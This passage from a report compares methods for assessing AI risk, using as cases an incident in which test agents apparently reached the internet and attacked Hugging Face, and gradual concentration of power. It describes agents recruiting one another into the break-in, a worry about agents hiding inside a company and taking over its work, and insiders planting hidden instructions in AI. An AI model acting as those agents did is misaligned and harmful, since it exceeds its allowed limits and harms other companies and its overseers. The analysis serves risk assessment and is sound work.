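People who agreed on the facts could have put the break-in near the bottom of a risk matrix's severity scale if they rated the damage done, or at the top if they rated what it might lead to. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Cotra nevertheless feels that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full takeover by AI. She worries that a later group of agents could hide inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group and gradually take over the company's work.

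A risk model would have done better if someone had updated it. Suppose an analyst in early May made these estimates, which are invented for illustration: a 5% chance that agents would reach the internet during a series of tests, a 20% chance that they would then attack another company, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop them in time. The chance of an attack that nobody stops is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5%. After the sightings in late May, the first estimate should have been close to 100%, which raises the result to about 10%. This calculation doesn't require an earlier break-in, but the analyst has to hear about the sightings, and at OpenAI that news didn't fully reach even the people who led the July response.

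On Wisakanto and colleagues' 54-cell grid, the same twentyfold increase would move an attack in the lowest severity band only from level 3 to level 4.

A model that treated the agents as independent would have been badly wrong about the scale. If one agent in 10,000 attacks another company on its own initiative, the chance of at least one attack among 20,000 agents is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The expected number of attackers, however, is only two. About 700 agents actually took part, because they shared their discoveries and drew one another into the attack. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

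The SaferAI models also leave unlisted causes out of the estimated risk. Analysts usually account for such causes by adding a "leak" term to a Bayesian network, but Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. In December 2025, they had judged that attacks by AI agents acting on their own would be a small part of cyber risk over the following 12 months. The break-in came seven months later. They may still have been right, since it probably cost very little compared with ordinary cybercrime, but it was unlikely to stand out in a model built to estimate average yearly damage.

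After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI could have measured this in June without any precedent. It would then have had a strong numerical reason to add protections to the tests, even with no idea how likely an attack on Hugging Face was.

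### When AI concentrates power

The gradual case, extreme power concentration, is easier to name. *PowerBench* (2026) summarises the definition Stead and Hobbs proposed in 2026, in which it consists of acquiring power, disempowering others and entrenching the result. The MIT taxonomy covers this risk in a subdomain that also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a company could find it on the list quickly.

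Experts can also rate the risk of power centralisation, and the Delphi panel placed it among the five most severe risks. But Saeri and colleagues warn that panel members may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. One might have pictured a coup, and another a company so powerful that governments avoid offending it. With no historical rate to start from, the experts also disagreed more about this risk than about some others, such as cybercrime. Their comments included causal claims about economies of scale in computing power, self-reinforcing advantages, and feedback between commercial and political power, but an average percentage omits these claims.

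Some routes can be written as a chain of events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how automated armies could make coups more likely, for example if insiders planted hidden instructions in the AI controlling those armies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest system. Nobody oversees them, they begin to use it for their own ends, and eventually they threaten the democratic order. Each step suggests a safeguard, such as requiring every use of the system to be logged for people outside the group.

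But the primer also describes an unintentional seizure of power, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. The start of that chain of events is much harder to identify.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading AI company has 30% of a market and the ratio of its size to its rivals' combined size grows by 30% a year. After ten years it has 86% of the market, although its share never rose by more than seven percentage points in a year. An event tree has to start from a first event, and there isn't one in this gradual growth.

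The company's growth may also weaken the checks on it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, recounts the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a dominant firm can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, and that this influence then helps the firm stay dominant. A bow-tie diagram would show a competition authority as a barrier. If the company's influence over the authority grows with its market share, the barrier is least reliable when people need it most, and a single estimate of its effectiveness would be misleading. The same study finds that concentration increases further up the supply chain, towards the inputs for AI models, while most research on concentration in AI is about the models themselves. A scenario about the best-known chatbot companies could therefore easily miss the suppliers in these more concentrated markets.

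Much more would have to happen for a large market share to lead to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably asks anyone who describes such a path to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Saeri and colleagues discuss one possible explanation. Rulers and companies currently need other people's labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces what these people contribute, their refusal may matter less.

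That is plausible but incomplete as a causal account. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Voters might instead demand new laws long before they lost the power to obtain them. A scenario writer has to include such reactions or explain why they would fail.

Systems-based analysis looks better suited to a problem made up of feedback loops, but STPA analysts would have trouble deciding who controls whom. A government regulates AI companies, the companies supply systems the government depends on, and both try to influence voters. None of them can impose a safety requirement on the whole arrangement. Carlucci and colleagues avoided this difficulty by limiting their study to one developer. They thought mixing the developer's losses with society's would make the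 analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

The same solution works for parts of the problem. An AI company could use STPA to examine who can grant unrestricted access to an unreleased model and who would notice any abuse. A ministry could ask whether it could keep operating if its AI supplier refused to cooperate. Neither would learn much about the market as a whole, where power might continue to concentrate even if every organisation passed its own analysis.

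Tests of AI models have a similar limit, because the technology may do exactly what its operators want. *PowerBench* tests how much a model helps users who seek to shift power, and whether that depends on who is asking. A developer could use it to compare models, but it doesn't measure whether power becomes more concentrated.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with competition between countries, is probably the closest attempt at a causal model. It uses a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow means that one quantity raises or lowers another. The method comes from system dynamics, the study of how feedback changes a system over time. In one part of the diagram, a country's progress in AI depends on resources such as specialised chips and water, so investing too little in them can hold back growth. In another, each country responds to its rival's strength. If relative power becomes their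 main concern, an arms race may follow even though neither country intended one.

This diagram suits the problem better than a chain does, because it needs no first event. But it has no numbers, so it can't show how quickly a loop would run or whether a shortage of chips would slow the race before it became dangerous. It also covers power between countries, whereas the fear of a takeover by a company or a small group is largely about power within them. To address that fear, an analyst would have to add courts, elections, regulators and company ownership, then estimate how strongly each affects the others. Without those estimates, two analysts could draw the same loops and still disagree about whether power will concentrate.

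### The families side by side

There seems to be no published trial in which independent teams applied the different families of methods to the same frontier AI system. Leveson and Thomas cite trials comparing STPA with older hazard analysis, but on other kinds of systems, and Carlucci and colleagues compared only systems methods with one another. The table therefore draws on separate studies and on the two cases above. Its cost entries are especially rough because the studies differed so much in size. Forecasts and matrices have their own column because people usually add them to a taxonomy or a set of scenarios.

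| | Taxonomies | Scenarios and risk models | Systems-based analysis | Forecasts and matrices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Broad; the MIT categories had room for both cases | Narrow; SaferAI modelled nine of 560 possible cyberattack scenarios | Usually one organisation or process | As broad as the list of risks that people rate |
| Causal detail | Very little | High along a chain, poor where there is no first event | High around decisions, warnings and delays | None in the final rating |
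| Interactions | Categories separate risks that act together | Weak in one-way diagrams; causal loops can show feedback | The main strength, but only for connections that analysts draw | The Delphi study did not measure them; cross-impact analysis can |
| Ranking | None; the number of entries is a poor guide | Possible with numbers, though estimates differ widely | Weak without incident records | The main purpose, but matrices can reverse the order |
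| Unprecedented events | Can prompt questions if a suitable category exists | Depend on someone imagining them; SaferAI's networks give unlisted routes no weight | A limit on response time can help even if nobody foresaw the cause | Experts can give estimates that nobody can yet check |
| Deliberate adversaries | Has categories for them, without their tactics | Good for familiar human attackers; weak if an AI system hides its abilities | STPA can include them; FRAM may miss them | Depends on which attackers the raters imagine |
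| Cost | Low for users, because others have built the categories | A story is cheap; a risk model can take experts a month of part-time work | Weeks of work, plus training | A workshop for a matrix; three survey rounds for the Delphi study |
| Ease of audit | Easy to see which categories a team considered, hard to see how well | Good if the assumptions are public and later events can test the numbers | Staff can test requirements in drills, but analysts draw different diagrams | Good if the original estimates and reasons stay with the ratings |
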